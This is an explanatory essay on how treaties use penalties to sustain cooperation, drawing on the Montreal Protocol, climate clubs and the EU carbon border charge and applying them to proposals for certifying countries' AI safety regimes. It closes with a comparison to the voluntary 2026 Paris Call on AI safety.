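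### What a penalty has to achieve

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* models a treaty in which, when a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by cutting their own emissions less. This punishment is weak and also harms everyone else. The paper contrasts it with denying the country something only members enjoy, such as access to a market, which harms mainly the country that left.

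The FAO example can be extended to show how strong such a penalty must be. Suppose each member's penalty costs an outsider an amount t. A country that leaves a coalition of k faces penalties from the other k − 1 members, so it stays if

t(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which simplifies to k ≤ 3 + 2t

With no penalty, the limit is three members. If t is 1, the limit is five, and if t is 3.5, all ten countries join.

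Trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, because those countries lose cheap imports. Suppose each member loses 1 for every outsider it penalises. In a coalition of four, a member's payoff is then 14 − 6 = 8, less than the 9.5 it would get with no agreement. In a coalition of five, it is 17.5 − 5 = 12.5. No country wants to be among the first four members unless it expects a fifth to join. A treaty can solve this problem by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it.

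### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which companies used in refrigerators and aerosol cans and which destroy the ozone layer. The treaty took effect in 1989, after at least eleven governments, together representing at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Members then had to stop trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop importing some products that contained them. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

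A country that stayed outside therefore risked losing both its supply and its export markets, and this risk grew with each new member. But the trade ban was only one reason to join. From 1990 a fund paid much of developing countries' costs, and they had ten extra years to comply. Chemical companies found substitutes sooner and more cheaply than many had expected. The American government had concluded that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Since nearly every country had several of these reasons, nobody can say how many joined because of the trade ban.

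The treaty's negotiators also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided that this wasn't feasible. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a clean circuit board looks the same whatever the factory washed it with. A ban on goods made with unsafe AI would face the same problem.

### Climate clubs

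The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for carbon in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, no effective coalition lasted without a tariff. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to sustain a large coalition at a moderate carbon price, though participation was harder to maintain at high prices.

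The tariff applies to all goods because most traded goods cause few emissions, so a carbon charge would affect little trade. Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods to the club, including $5 billion of steel and cement. A 2% tariff on everything would cost $2 billion, while a carbon charge adding 10% to the price of the steel and cement would cost $0.5 billion. The uniform tariff is therefore the stronger threat, but it punishes exporters whose goods cause few emissions and conflicts more clearly with trade law.

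*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares carbon border taxes with clubs that use trade penalties to make countries join. Even the best border taxes achieved very little of the emissions cut that an ideal global policy would. The clubs achieved a large part of it, and how much depended on which countries started the club. A border tax changes what exporters pay but gives their government little reason to change its policy, whereas a government can end a club's penalty by joining.

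The Climate Club that governments have set up has no tariff on outsiders, unlike the club Nordhaus proposed. The German Environment Agency's *Approaches to Carbon Leakage in Carbon Pricing Policies* (2025) describes it as a forum where countries discuss how to reduce industrial emissions. It also works towards common principles on leakage.

### The EU's border charge

The EU has chosen a border carbon adjustment instead of a uniform tariff. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. In 2023 importers began reporting the emissions from making these goods, and since January 2026 they have owed a carbon charge on imports. The charge starts small because European producers still receive some free emissions allowances, which the EU is phasing out by 2034.

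The EU subtracts any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad from what the importer owes. Suppose the EU price is €80 a tonne of carbon dioxide and a foreign mill emits two tonnes for each tonne of steel. The importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the mill's own government charges €30 a tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes only €100, and the other €60 goes to that government instead of the EU. This gives foreign governments a reason to adopt a carbon price. The reason is weak for a country that sends only a small part of its steel to Europe, because the new price would apply to the rest too.

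A simulation in *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) suggests that the pressure is slight. It applied the charge to every industry in the EU's emissions trading system, far more than the charge covers now. Emissions from making the EU's imports fell by 8.84%, but by only 5.19% across the whole supply chain. The reduction was smaller because importers switched to goods outside the charge, and producers of those goods also used carbon-intensive materials.

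Emissions outside the EU fell by only 0.11%, a small case of negative leakage. Spending there fell by only 0.02%, which gives other governments little reason to change their climate policies. The EU's own spending rose by 0.04%, so maintaining the charge would cost it nothing.

By late 2025, California, Norway and the UK had also adopted or announced border adjustments, and six more countries were discussing them, including Australia, Japan and the United States, according to the German Environment Agency. This isn't strong evidence that the EU influenced them. California's adjustment applies to electricity and is older than the EU's, and Norway already takes part in the EU trading system. The agency gives a domestic reason for the trend, which is that governments can't reach net-zero emissions if they keep protecting heavy industry by exempting it from the carbon price.

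A better sign of influence would be a foreign government starting to charge its own exporters for carbon. In 2025 China extended its national carbon trading system to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the EU charge covers. But China had been planning for years to add more industries, so the EU charge may have affected only the timing.

It is also too early to measure much. Importers will buy the first certificates, for goods imported in 2026, in February 2027 at the earliest. IISD's *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026* (2026) finds that border adjustments have moderate effects on trade overall, with differences between partner countries, and reports growing tension over them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules require a country to treat the same product alike wherever it comes from, while the EU charges more for steel from a dirtier mill. The European Commission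 replies that foreign and European producers face the same carbon cost.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose something closer to a club for AI, covering only civilian uses. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that adopt and enforce them. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries AI chips.

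National regulators would do the inspecting and would license AI developers, large training runs and data centres. Trager and colleagues suggested thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model, a hundred times lower than California's, and 1,000 chips for a data centre. They expected that regulators would have to adjust the model threshold as methods improved. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The international body would check whether each country's system works, so it would need fewer of the developers' secrets than if it inspected the developers itself. Small countries could ask it to monitor companies for them.

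Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency sets safety standards and audits how well each country enforces them. If a country falls short, the United States can bar its airlines. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the UN agency's standards.

The strongest version of the proposal would also make enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. In most agreements, someone has to find the political will to punish a country that breaks the rules, and each member would rather leave this to others. Here, enforcement would happen by default, and members would have to act together to avoid it. But if one large market left, others could follow until little of the agreement remained.

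A coalition could start as a small group of allies, who would trust one another with sensitive information and could agree quickly. But other countries might then see the standards as a tool of that group and refuse to follow them.

Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force as evidence that outside pressure can change national laws. The task force assesses countries' rules against money laundering and lists the countries that fall short. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But these figures measure laws and procedures, and it is much harder to know whether criminals launder less money.

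The threat to withhold chips would affect countries differently. Chip supply is concentrated enough for a few governments to cut off almost anyone, and a country like Malaysia, whose data centres run on imported chips, would lose a lot. China would lose much less, since the United States already restricts its supply and China itself has held back many of the chips that the United States approved. Under the proposal, certification would be required to buy chips but probably would not be enough, so China could meet every safety standard and still not get them. The offer of chips would influence China only if members were willing to sell to it once it met the standards.

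### What a border can check

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and that the methods would need further development. How hard AI is to control depends on the form in which it crosses the border.

| What enters the country | Who could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Customs officers | Smuggling |
| A car or robot with AI inside | Product-safety authorities | The maker can change the software after the sale |
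| A hosted model | Cloud companies, app stores and business customers | Individuals can disguise their location |
| Downloaded weights | Regulators, if a business uses the model | Nobody controls the download |
| Goods or code that someone designed with AI | Almost nobody | The product may show no trace of the model |

A border charge on carbon also depends on emissions that can't be seen in the product, since two bars of steel look alike whatever their makers emitted. The importer has to supply evidence of those emissions, and the EU can assume they were high if there is none. Under a similar AI rule, regulators could presume that a product used uncertified AI unless the importer showed otherwise. This would be practical for a car with one main model inside, but if a machine's designers, suppliers and accountants all used different AI tools, the documents would be long and easy to falsify.

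Hosted services, like most international payments, don't pass through customs. Governments control payments by making banks check their customers, and they could give similar duties to cloud companies, app stores and large business users. A hospital that needs a lawful supplier would probably comply. Individuals would be harder to stop, as American states found when they required age checks on adult websites.

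For open-weight models, a regulator could forbid domestic companies from building products on uncertified weights and ask them to disclose which model they use. These rules would affect a company like Airbnb, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who runs the model on a rented server.

The size of the penalty is another problem. A ban limited to AI services would cost China little if its companies earn most of their money at home or give their models away. A ban on all goods made with the help of uncertified AI could eventually cover most of what a modern economy exports. That would be severe enough to matter, but members would lose so much trade that outsiders might doubt they would impose it. A tariff on all goods from uncertified countries, like the one Nordhaus proposed, would avoid both extremes, and customs officers would need to know only which country the goods came from.

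Trade law leaves some room for these measures. Trager and colleagues point to WTO exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security interests. Restrictions based on an international standard are also easier to defend than those based on one country's own rule. A tariff on unrelated goods would be harder to justify as a safety measure than a ban on the AI product itself.

### The Paris Call

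Governments and companies have so far preferred a voluntary approach. The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, has no trade penalties. Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

They promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

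Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

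| | Certification proposal | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes commitments | Governments | Governments and companies |
| Standard | Minimum rules that every member enforces | A common framework still to come; no shared risk limits |
| Who checks | National regulators, with international audits of their work | National authorities and outside evaluators |
| Cost of staying outside | Loss of AI exports and chips | None |

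In Barrett's terms, the Paris Call requires little more than the one unit that each signatory would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI already had plans for managing severe risks. Companies also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little where standards are voluntary, as American federal ones are. Competitors probably joined because signing required so little of them, and Google and Meta lose nothing under the declaration by staying out.

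The common tests could still be useful to a stricter agreement later. Before members can penalise a country for unsafe AI, they need a way to measure safety that the country can't easily dismiss as biased. If the signatories publish comparable results for their own models, other governments can run the same tests on open-weight models from China and compare the results. They could test hosted models with ordinary access, but would still need a company's cooperation to test systems it uses internally.
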